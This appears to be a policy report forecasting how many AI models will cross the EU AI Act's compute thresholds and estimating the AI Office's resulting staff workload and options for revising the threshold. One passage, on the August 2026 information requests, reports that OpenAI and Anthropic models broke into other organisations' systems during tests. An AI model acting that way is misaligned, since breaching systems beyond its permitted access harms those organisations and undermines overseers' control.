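In the next range down, models are ten times smaller and get a tenth of the compute, so there are 14 of them as well. Every factor of ten between the threshold and the largest run adds another 14 models a year:

new models per year ≈ 14 × log10(largest run ÷ threshold)

(Anyone who compares this with the example in Kumar and Manning's appendix should know that it prints the average model sizes ten times too small, though its model counts are right.)

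The forecast treats Grok 4 as the largest run of 2025, at 50 times the EU threshold. If the largest run keeps its 20% share of the total, it grows as fast as the total. For simplicity, the table uses growth of 4.1-fold a year. The last column also accounts for growth in the number of models by raising the 14 by 18% a year. Epoch AI found that the yearly number of notable models with a compute estimate had grown at that rate since 2010.

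| Year | Largest run ÷ threshold | Factors of ten | New models, 14 per factor of ten | New models, with the 14 growing 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 50 | 1.70 | 24 | 24 |
| 2026 | 205 | 2.31 | 32 | 38 |
| 2027 | 841 | 2.92 | 41 | 57 |
| 2028 | 3,446 | 3.54 | 50 | 81 |
| Total | | | 147 | 200 |

With the 23 models from before 2025, the fixed rate of 14 gives 170 by the end of 2028, compared with the published median of 165. The match depends partly on the assumption that the largest run takes 20% of the compute. At 5%, there would be 57 models in each factor of ten, and at 50%, about six. This is one reason the published range is so wide.

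The threshold is fixed while the largest training run keeps growing, so the gap between them widens every year. With 4.1-fold annual growth, about nine more new models cross the threshold each year than the year before. The total therefore rises by more each year, but its percentage growth slows. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the 10^25 FLOP threshold nearly doubles in 2025 but rises by only 41% in 2028.

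Between 2025 and 2028, larger training runs alone would multiply the yearly number of models that cross the threshold by 2.08, and 18% annual growth in the total number of models alone would multiply it by 1.64. Together they multiply it by 2.08 × 1.64 ≈ 3.4, from 24 to 81.

The assumption about how compute is divided among models is more doubtful than the growth rate. Because their data probably miss many smaller models, Kumar and Manning ran one variation with k between 0.5 and 0.7, which gives smaller models a larger share. The median for 2028 then rises from 165 to 359. Two milder variations, one with a lower k and one with a larger share of compute for training, both give 221. But the paper prints identical tables for the two, so one of them is probably a mistake.

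### Epoch AI's three scenarios

Epoch AI works in the opposite direction, estimating the largest training run first and then the models below it. Three of its six inputs determine the size of the largest run: the cost of the hardware, the computing speed a dollar buys, and how long the run lasts. The other three are the total number of notable models a year, how many of them use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, and how compute was distributed across models from 2010 to 2024. A program draws the year's models from that distribution, adjusted to have the right number near the top, and counts those above each threshold.

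Three of the inputs differ between the scenarios, and the table gives their values for 2030 along with the results.

| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware for the largest run | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models per year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Models near the largest run | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 | 10 | 30 | 80 |
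| Total above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the computing clusters already under construction, are disappointed by the results and stop building bigger ones. In the aggressive scenario, investors believe that AI will soon automate much of the economy. The median continues past trends, but its figures are not quite consistent. Epoch AI starts from a $3 billion cluster at the beginning of 2025 and says spending will grow about threefold a year until 2030. At that rate, spending would pass $200 billion before the end of 2028, so the figure for 2030 implies slower growth.

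The lower figure probably comes from a check on electricity. Early versions of the median and aggressive scenarios needed more power in 2030 than seemed feasible, and Epoch AI cut the median investment from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Training all the models in the median scenario would still take around 50 gigawatts, half of what Epoch AI expected all AI to use worldwide. The aggressive scenario would take 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI calls plausible but unlikely. The figure of 528 is therefore less likely than 61, which matters to a reader who wants an upper limit for planning.

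The two forecasts are easy to misalign, because one gives totals for the end of a year and the other for the start. On the same dates, the medians for 10^26 FLOP are:

| Date | Kumar and Manning | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 7 | 10 |
| End of 2026 | 24 | 30 |
| End of 2027 | 47 | 80 |

Epoch AI's median forecast for the end of 2027 is almost at the top of Kumar and Manning's range of 27 to 81 models. This is probably partly because Epoch AI projects that the largest training run will grow 4.6-fold a year and that the number of models will also grow, while Kumar and Manning reduce the share of compute used for training in 2027.

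Both groups tested their methods on past years. Kumar and Manning's 90% ranges contained every actual total from 2020 to 2023, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, so this is weak evidence that it can predict. Epoch AI ran a harder test, using only data up to 2022 to predict the number of new models in 2024. It missed by five models on average across four thresholds, which is a large error for a threshold that only a few models cross each year. With data up to 2019, the average miss was 8.5.

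### Models that the forecasts leave out

A model enters the database of notable models if it meets at least one of five conditions: over 1,000 citations, a training cost above $1 million, over a million monthly users, record performance on a recognised test, or clear historical importance. Models far below the largest training run often meet none of them. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP. Only 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had a compute estimate. Epoch AI based its forecast on notable models with an estimate, so it warned that the true number could be at least four times as high at compute levels 100 or 1,000 times below the largest training run.

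By 2028, the EU threshold could be that far behind, since the hand calculation puts it three and a half orders of magnitude below the largest run. Multiplying the 165 models by four would still be too pessimistic, because runs at the EU threshold would probably meet the cost condition. Heim and Koessler's optimistic price for a run of 10^25 FLOP was about $7 million, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts the yearly gain in chip performance per dollar at 49%. After four years of such gains, the run would cost about $1.4 million, which is enough to make the model notable. A run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $70,000 even before those gains, too little to meet the condition. The models missing from the forecast at the EU threshold are therefore more likely to be ones that Epoch AI never found, or for which it had too little information to estimate the compute.

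Because of such gaps, Kumar and Manning suggest paying attention to the upper end of their range.

Kumar and Manning also warn that their totals are not counts of models the law covers. Some of the models will be available only outside the EU, and others may fall outside the Act for the reasons that applied to the mid-2025 list. The rules might also discourage companies from releasing models in Europe. The forecast leaves out models that companies create by modifying someone else's, which could add to the number covered. Kumar and Manning did not estimate the size of these effects. As an illustration, if the share of models that probably reached the EU stayed at 27 out of 33, as in mid-2025, the median of 77 for the end of 2026 would become 63. That share could easily change as more Chinese companies cross the threshold.

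### The forecasts in late 2026

Nobody appears to have published a full count to compare with the forecasts, since Epoch AI's list still has the 33 models it had in mid-2025. Of these, 22 were announced by the end of 2024 and 11 in roughly the first half of 2025. At the same pace, the total would have reached 44 by the end of 2025, one fewer than Kumar and Manning's median forecast.

There is less evidence for the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Grok-3, Grok 4 and, less certainly, Claude Opus 4 have public estimates above it. Three models would be at the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range for the end of 2025 and well below Epoch AI's forecast of ten. But the list ends in mid-2025, and some of its models may be wrongly placed above or below the threshold.

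Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on both sides of the threshold. Epoch AI's list gives 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, estimated from test scores. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of training at roughly $200 million for GPT-4.5 and about $500 million for Grok 4. If compute is proportional to cost, scaling down from Grok 4 gives about 2 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4.5.

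**GPT-5's training compute.** GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, which would make it the first GPT model to use less than its predecessor. The same article attributes this to OpenAI's focus on post-training, the work that follows the large pre-training run. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments and more time than OpenAI had under pressure from competitors.

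This makes little difference to the EU count. If the list's figure for GPT-4.5 is right, GPT-5 could have used 80% less compute than GPT-4.5 and still exceeded 10^25 FLOP. It matters much more at 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, which puts them below about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If leading developers stay in that range, they will keep adding models above the EU threshold but none above 10^26.

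Both forecasts depend on the largest training run continuing to grow. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and in September 2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 4.6-fold a year would have produced a run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Epoch AI's page may be out of date, as its entry for the largest data centre is, or a larger run may be secret. Epoch AI had predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, which Epoch AI's *Data Insights* ranks first on its index of capabilities, but that ranking is based on test results and doesn't show how much compute the model took.

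The hardware for a much larger run exists. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100 chips. At the peak speed the Commission assumes for an H100 and 40% utilisation, 100 days would be enough for

1.5 × 10^6 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

or ten times Grok 4. Whether a company wants to tie up all its chips for three months is another matter. In autumn 2025, Josh You told Transformer that he did not expect a new pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027. Kumar and Manning's median has two models at that scale by the end of 2026, though their range includes zero.

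If the largest run does not grow in 2026 and then resumes growing 4.1-fold a year, the hand calculation gives 144 models above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 instead of 170, a fall of 15%. The number above 10^26 FLOP falls from 91 to 65, or by 28%. The largest run is already so far above the EU threshold that a year's delay in its growth hardly changes the outlook for the regulator.

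Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, was growing tenfold every four months. Starting at 1% of pre-training compute, it would equal pre-training after eight months, though Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much beyond a year. A model whose post-training adds 1% needs 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training to reach the 10^25 threshold, but one whose post-training equals its pre-training needs only 5 × 10^24. Growth in post-training therefore raises the number of models above the threshold, while the savings on pre-training lower it, and there is no good evidence on which effect is larger. Kumar and Manning include post-training in their training compute, whereas Epoch AI's forecast counts only new training runs.

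**Total compute.** Kumar and Manning took their figure for the growth of chip capacity, 2.25-fold a year, from Dean. It was slightly too low, as Epoch AI found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to autumn 2026. Even at that rate, the share of capacity used for AI work would have to grow nearly 1.6-fold a year to reach their overall growth rate of 4.1-fold, and no share can grow that fast for long. Epoch AI has found that the leading laboratories do not yet use most AI compute, so they can increase their share for now. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how many chips the industry can make.

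The assumed 40% share of compute for training released models looks too high, at least for OpenAI. Epoch AI's analysis of media reports indicates that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving customers. But a 20% share would halve the largest run in the hand calculation and reduce the count by only about four models a year.

Longer training runs are another source of growth that may end soon. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the increase in training compute since 2018 to them. It projects that, on current trends, runs will reach about nine months around 2027, and that beyond this length developers would do better to wait for better chips than to start training sooner. If runs stopped getting longer, compute growth would slow from fivefold a year to about threefold, unless developers used more chips instead.

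Outsiders may never know whether the forecasts were right, because compute figures are missing for some models. For its study of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4o took between 10^25 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP and that Sora Turbo, a video model, took between 10^24 and 10^26, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure lies outside the range. GPT-4o very probably counts towards the EU total, but Sora Turbo could be on either side of the EU threshold.

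Secrecy could also make a correct forecast look wrong. Epoch AI predicted how many notable models with a known compute figure would cross each threshold, and the yearly number of such models has fallen slightly since 2021, partly because developers publish less. If that continues, the database could show fewer than 30 models above 10^26 FLOP at the start of 2027 even if companies had trained 50. A low count would be stronger evidence against the forecast for 10^25 FLOP, because rough estimates are usually enough to place a large model above that threshold. If a careful search at the end of 2026 found fewer than 51 models above 10^25 FLOP, the bottom of Kumar and Manning's range, their method would probably be at fault.

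## Convert the count into notifications and staff time

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will be above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028, five times as many as on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. The AI Office's work will probably grow more slowly, because part of it depends on the number of companies and part on how many new models they train each year. With the hours assumed below, it grows about 2.4-fold. The officials who supervise these models could probably still read everything they receive, but they would have little time left to test the models.

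### What the AI Office receives

Providers submit their documents through EU SEND, a secure online platform. A model's file starts with the notification, which normally arrives before the large pre-training run and may include the provider's argument that the model poses no systemic risk.

The documents a company sends next depend on whether it has signed the code of practice. A signatory sends a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits systemic risks across all its models, and a Model Report for each model. A company that has not signed sends a report on how it intends to comply with the Act. Both must report serious incidents.

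The table takes these items from the European Commission's page for providers and adds the quantity each depends on. The last row comes from the Commission's list of general obligations.

| What the provider sends | Who sends it | Grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Every provider | New models |
| Argument that the model poses no systemic risk | Providers that choose to make one | New models |
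| Safety and Security Framework, and its updates | Signatories | Providers |
| Report on how the company will comply | Non-signatories | Providers |
| Model Report | Signatories | New models |
| Updates to a Model Report | Signatories | Stock of models |
| Request for reassessment | Providers of models the Commission has designated | Stock of models |
| Serious-incident report | Every provider | Incidents |
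| Technical documentation | Any provider, when the AI Office asks | The AI Office's own requests |

The Commission's definition of a model shifts some of this work from notifications to updates. If a company turns an existing model into a reasoning version, the two count as one model, so the company sends the AI Office an update instead of a new notification. A company that trains one large base model a year and releases six versions of it sends one notification but may need to revise its Model Report several times.

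### How many notifications have arrived

It is unclear how many notifications the AI Office has received. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, reports that providers sent the office information in the first year, so it has presumably received some notifications.

Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply 22 new models in 2025 and 32 in 2026. If releases were evenly spaced, about nine came out between August and December 2025 and 24 between January and September 2026. The total of 33 happens to match the number on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. If 27 of the 33 reached the EU, as on that list, providers should have sent about 27 notifications by October 2026. The real number could easily be ten higher or lower. Providers notify the Commission months before release, which raises the number, but some may not have notified at all, which would lower it.

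Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, which would be a better check, but it is unclear whether the Commission has done so. Even a complete list would differ from the number of notifications, because it would leave out models that companies abandoned before release and models whose presumption of systemic risk they rebutted. It would also include any that the Commission designated without a notification.

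The number of companies that have signed the code's safety chapter is also uncertain. The Commission's list of signatories includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Meta refused to sign. Counting all signatories would be a poor way to estimate how many companies owe the AI Office a framework, because a company can sign the code without having a model above the threshold.

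### A workload sum

The table gives an assumed number of staff hours for each of the four quantities. None of these figures comes from the AI Office. BIS's figure of 5,000 hours a year for the American rule doesn't help because it covered the companies' time, not the government's.

| Quantity | Assumed hours a year | What the hours cover |
|---|---|---|
| Each provider (P) | 400 | Four specialists read the framework for a week each, and meetings and letters take 240 hours |
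| Each new model (N) | 200 | Four specialists read the Model Report for a week each, and the notification takes 40 hours |
| Each model in stock (S) | 40 | One specialist spends a week on the year's updates |
| Each serious incident (I) | 100 | Two officials work on it for a little over a week |

There are four specialists because the Commission has singled out four systemic risks, which tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* lists as chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The total number of hours is then

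H = 400P + 200N + 40S + 100I

For "a handful", suppose five providers each train one new model a year and each have two on the market. The mid-2025 list has 12 providers and 33 models. Eleven of those models are from roughly the first half of 2025, so at that rate there would be about 22 new models a year.

Going from 33 models to 165 in three and a half years takes about 38 new models a year:

(165 − 33) ÷ 3.5 ≈ 38

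Kumar and Manning did not forecast the number of providers, so the 25 in the last column is another assumption, about twice the 2025 figure. The rate of one serious incident a year for every ten models is also an assumption.

| | A handful | Mid-2025 list | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers | 5 | 12 | 25 |
| New models a year | 5 | 22 | 38 |
| Models in stock | 10 | 33 | 165 |
| Serious incidents a year | 1 | 3 | 17 |
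| Hours for providers | 2,000 | 4,800 | 10,000 |
| Hours for new models | 1,000 | 4,400 | 7,600 |
| Hours for the stock | 400 | 1,320 | 6,600 |
| Hours for incidents | 100 | 300 | 1,700 |
| Total hours | 3,500 | 10,820 | 25,900 |
| Full-time staff, at 1,600 hours a year | 2.2 | 6.8 | 16.2 |

Notifications themselves are a small burden, since even 38 a year is fewer than one a week. In the same forecast, the yearly number of new models rises to 48 in 2028, but the extra ten would add only 2,000 staff hours.

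Providers take up the most time in all three cases, though their share falls from 57% to 39%. This ranking is sensitive to the hours assumed per model. In the 2028 case, new models would take the most time if each needed more than about 263 hours instead of 200, and the stock would take the most if each model in it needed more than about 61 hours instead of 40. Hours for the stock also grow much faster than those for providers or new models, from 400 to 6,600, because companies add models faster than they withdraw them.

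The middle column is hypothetical because models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so their files could arrive together. Of the 33 models, about 23 were probably available in the EU and still on offer in mid-2025. If they all stay on the market, reading their notifications and reports will take another 4,600 hours around the summer of 2027, or nearly three people's work for a year. But the deadline gives companies a reason to withdraw models, and they will probably withdraw many of these before it arrives.

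The total so far covers reading and correspondence. The AI Office can also demand access to a model and test it, which takes much longer. If a full evaluation takes five people five weeks, or 1,000 hours, testing every new model would add 5,000 hours for the handful, 22,000 for the mid-2025 list and 38,000 for 2028. In each case, that is more than all the other work combined. The number of models the AI Office chooses to test therefore affects the total more than any of the four quantities in the formula.

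### The staff available

The AI Office has more than 140 employees, and over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, which supervises the most advanced models. Most of the 40 have technical backgrounds. Most of the office's employees do other work, such as supporting research or promoting the use of AI. The staff figures come from an answer to the European Parliament by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

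Other figures for the unit's staff are slightly lower. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives 36 for late July 2026, and tportal, citing Politico, gives 37. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a New York Times estimate of about 40. The differences are too small to affect the calculation.

At 1,600 hours a year each, 36 people work 57,600 hours a year. They can't spend all that time on individual models, because they also write guidance, arrange contracts and advise the rest of the Commission. If they can spend half of it on models, they have 28,800 hours. The table shows how many full evaluations the unit could carry out after reading everything it receives.

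| | A handful | Mid-2025 list | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours available | 28,800 | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| Hours for reading and correspondence | 3,500 | 10,820 | 25,900 |
| Hours left | 25,300 | 17,980 | 2,900 |
| Full evaluations possible | 25 | 18 | 3 |
| New models that year | 5 | 22 | 38 |

With a handful of providers, the unit could test every new model several times. At the level of the mid-2025 list, it could test about four in five new models, and in 2028 it could test fewer than one in ten. But if the AI Office never intended to test most models, the increase adds much less to its workload.

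Eight think tanks want the unit to have 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). If those people had half their time available, they could read everything in the 2028 case and still spend about 2,700 hours testing each new model. AI researcher Théophile Touzet estimates that about 35 people in the unit now work on the most powerful models, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*. The newspaper adds that the job will probably take more than 150. In European Business Review, a member of the European Parliament called for over 200 people in the AI safety unit and one other unit combined.

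More staff are coming, but it is hard to tell how many will work on these models. The AI Office is gaining 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to an Associated Press report in WTOP News, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). That is nearly the size of the existing unit, so the reporter may have mistaken current staff for new recruits. Forkast, a less reliable source, reports that the office is seeking 40 contract staff, including lawyers and paralegals, which would bring its total to about 165. Forkast seems to have added the 40 to the "more than 125" staff listed on the European Commission's page. Adding them to the 140 that Virkkunen gave would make the total about 180.

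The AI Office has had difficulty hiring. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, writes that its technology specialists work on annually renewable contracts that can last at most six years. AI companies pay far more. The British government offers technical experts at its AI Security Institute double the normal civil-service salary and approves their hiring faster. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article puts the AI Office's funding at €46.5 million, less than half the institute's initial £100 million.

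The AI safety unit also had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, tportal reports. The director of the AI Office ran it during that time, while the code of practice was being developed and the first notifications fell due. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* contrasts the AI Office with the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act, which was larger and had years of experience enforcing competition law.

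### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first used its new powers in August 2026, when it formally asked companies for information. Much of what the Commission has disclosed about these requests comes from interviews and press briefings, and the reports differ on the date and on who received which questions.

The most likely date of the AI Office's first requests for information is Monday 24 August. Mätzler gives this date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, and he is well placed to know because his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. The date also fits Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, a 26 August article based on an interview with Virkkunen, who said the Commission had used the powers for the first time that week.

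Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had also reported the requests on the 26th. The 29th was a Saturday, and Virkkunen posted about enforcement on LinkedIn that weekend, according to an AFP report in The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Mondaq may have given the date of her post instead of the date of the requests.

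TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the requests had gone to more than 30 companies in two main areas, so his figure seems to be a total. Euractiv reports that some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security, and that more than 30 companies received separate questions about copyright. Mondaq describes the same division. Arab 48 links all of the more than 30 companies to safety and security, which probably merges the two sets.

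It seems that more than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules, and that an unknown but probably smaller number had to answer questions about safety. Mätzler's account supports this, since he writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. This work depends on how many companies make general-purpose models of any size, so the workload sum does not include it and a higher threshold would not reduce it. If each of 30 replies took 20 hours to read, which is also an assumption, the AI Office would need 600 hours, about as much as for three new models above the threshold.

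The safety questions covered how companies protect models against theft, what access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model's use after release. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies asked, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. The companies had voluntarily given the AI Office some documents, which officials found insufficient.

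This suggests that the assumed 100 hours per incident is far too low for a serious case. The officials had to assess the first documents, write formal questions and assess the replies while the law was unclear. Uuk's newsletter, citing the New York Times, notes that the Act generally exempts tests done before a model's release. If these two incidents took 2,000 hours each, together they would take more time than a year's reading for the handful of providers.

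Incidents could then become the largest item for reasons mostly unrelated to the number of models above the threshold. Both incidents involved companies with several of the largest models, and a dozen models just above 10^25 FLOP might cause no incidents.

### Do more models mean proportionally more work?

If each task keeps taking the same number of hours, the calculated workload grows 2.4-fold between the mid-2025 list and 2028, while the total number of models grows fivefold. The AI Office also has several ways to spend less time on each model.

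Companies reuse much of their documentation, so once officials know how a company tests its models, they should be able to read its next report faster. If ten companies trained all 38 new models of 2028, and each company's second and later reports took half as long, the AI Office would save 2,240 hours, or about 9% of the total. The saving is modest because the formula already counts the framework only once per company. There would be no saving on a report if the company had changed its methods or the new model could do something that earlier ones could not, because officials should read those reports in full.

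The AI Office can also concentrate on the highest-risk models. It already does something similar with companies. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the August requests left out some providers because the Commission had been in close contact with them for months. If in 2028 the unit gave the full 200 hours to each of the 13 most capable of the 38 new models and 50 hours to each of the others, it would save 3,750 hours. It could also read updates only for models that newer ones have not replaced, which made up 18 of the 33 models on the mid-2025 list. At the same proportion, 90 of the 165 models would still need attention, and the unit would save another 3,000 hours.

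These two savings reduce the total from 25,900 hours to 19,150. The unit could then do nine full evaluations a year instead of three, and 13 would be enough to cover all the most capable models.

Sorting files this way is risky because officials would have to judge a model before examining it closely, largely from what its provider has written. They might also focus on whatever has recently gone wrong. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights organisation, warned in Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. A model that manipulates people or discriminates against them may never cause an incident dramatic enough to attract attention.

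Outside evaluators can help more than either of these measures because they can take over the most time-consuming task. Farrell mentions a €9 million tender for third-party evaluations. At an assumed €150 an hour, this would pay for 60,000 hours, enough for 60 evaluations of 1,000 hours each, or 20 a year if the money lasts three years. Someone at the AI Office would still have to commission each evaluation and interpret the results. If this takes 200 hours per evaluation, covering the 13 most capable models would take 2,600 hours of the unit's time, which is well within its capacity.

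That calculation is probably optimistic because it leaves out the cost of computing. Some of the money will also go to developing new tests. The European Commission says its tender for technical assistance on AI safety includes a separate contract for evaluating AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The legal arrangements for using outside help are in place. An EU regulation in force since 10 August 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how providers must give access to their models and how the Commission appoints independent experts. The Commission also has a scientific panel of 60 experts and, since August, a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. It is building its own secure test environments,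 etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. These could make later evaluations quicker, but building them takes work now.

Outside experts can't rule that a company has broken the law, though, or fine it. If an evaluation finds a problem, officials have to hear the company's objections and defend their decision, possibly in court. One contested case could take more of their time than dozens of routine reports, and companies with little to lose from a delay have good reason to contest.

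The AI Office's other duties are also growing. According to Mondaq, besides general-purpose models, it now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own model and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Other units may do most of this work. But if it took a quarter of the AI safety unit's 28,800 available hours, 21,600 would be left, and in 2028 the unit could no longer read every document in full, even if it tested no models.

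## Decide whether to change the threshold

The European Commission can change the 10^25 FLOP threshold without a new law, possibly within five months of publishing a draft. Experts and some EU governments had asked it to, but it had not done so by early October 2026. The best-known proposal, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, would exclude almost every model with a compute estimate on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list. It would probably also have excluded GPT-5, which was among the most capable models in the world when OpenAI released it in August 2025.

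### The legal route

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts amending the threshold and adding benchmarks and indicators as the technology develops. This duty applies only when a change is necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, and the Commission decides when that is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a paper on enforcing compute rules through chips, notes that the article has no formula for automatic adjustment.

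Under Article 97 of the Act, the Commission drafts the delegated act and consults experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, receive the documents at the same time as those experts and can send their own experts to the meetings. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes this arrangement for other delegated acts under the same law. The Commission normally opens the draft to public comment for four weeks.

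After the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Either can block the act, but neither can amend it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to block it, currently 361 of 720. The Council needs a qualified majority of governments, so no single government can block it. If neither institution objects, the act enters into force when the period ends, or earlier if both confirm that they will not object.

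If the Commission published a draft at the start of November 2026 and adopted it on 1 December, the new threshold could apply from 1 March 2027, or from 1 June with the extension. Both dates fall before 2 August 2027, when the duties begin for models that were on the market before August 2025. Without a new threshold, the AI Office would receive about 23 files for these models around that time. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only Grok-3 and perhaps Claude Opus 4 would remain covered among the models with a compute estimate, which would save up to 4,200 of the 4,600 hours assumed for reading the files. A delegated act in 2028 would come too late to save those hours.

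A delegated act is better suited to changing the number in the threshold than to introducing a new kind of rule. It can change only non-essential parts of a law, so exempting companies with low revenue would probably require Parliament and the Council to amend the Act. It is less clear whether the Commission could replace 10^25 with a formula tied to the largest training run. A threshold based on the number of users would be easier to defend, because Recital 111 of the Act allows thresholds to take into account how a model reaches the market and how many users it may affect.

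### What the 2026 amendments left alone

Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the AI Act in July 2026, but they did not. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, changes Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them, so Article 51 keeps its old wording. The regulation entered into force on 27 July. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that it did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models.

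The same regulation requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety laws, but the legislators set no deadline for reviewing the compute threshold. Officials with limited time will probably work on the overlaps first.

The regulation also adds a sentence to Article 64 that entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcing the Act. The provision could ease the workload without changing the threshold, but it applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so it guarantees no particular sum. Uuk reported on 6 October 2026 that the Commission still faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

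Amending the law need not take much longer than a delegated act. The Commission published the draft amendments on 19 November 2025 (the date on Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*), and they were in force just over eight months later. But Parliament and the governments were in a hurry because the rules for high-risk AI systems were about to apply, and an amendment about compute would have no such deadline.

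### Who wants a change

The Commission acknowledged in spring 2025 that the threshold might need adjusting. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons, for its article *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that developers had probably trained large numbers of models above the threshold. He added that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that frontier capabilities were possible with less compute. The first point is a reason to raise the threshold and the second is a reason to lower it, but Regnier did not say which mattered more.

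In a July 2025 statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, the chapter's chairs listed four ways to keep the duties focused on the most advanced models. The Commission could update the threshold (the chairs did not propose a number), give companies a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption of systemic risk, explore thresholds based on capabilities, or announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

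Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because the current one also covers earlier generations of models that probably pose no systemic risk. They want the threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models and suggest reviewing it twice a year. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service, published the study, but the editors state that the recommendation represents neither the Commission's position nor their own. Jaime Sevilla, one of the study's four co-authors, directs Epoch AI, so the proposal and the count of 33 are not fully independent of each other.

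The study's forecast has not held up well. It gives a range of 25 to 2,007 models above 10^25 FLOP across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and warns that hundreds might exceed the threshold by 2026. Kumar and Manning's median estimate for the end of 2026 is 77, with an upper limit of 119. The workload described in the study's warning may still arrive, but later.

In February 2026 the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which summarises an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The criteria for systemic risk were on a separate, lower-priority list. These are probably the criteria for designating individual models below the threshold. If so, the Commission planned to reconsider the threshold before improving the main safeguard against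 setting it too high.

Two months later, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for MLex, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the following months. The chairs and Erben and colleagues are among the experts who had called for a change by then, but it is unclear which governments had. The two reports do not conflict, because a review could leave the number unchanged.

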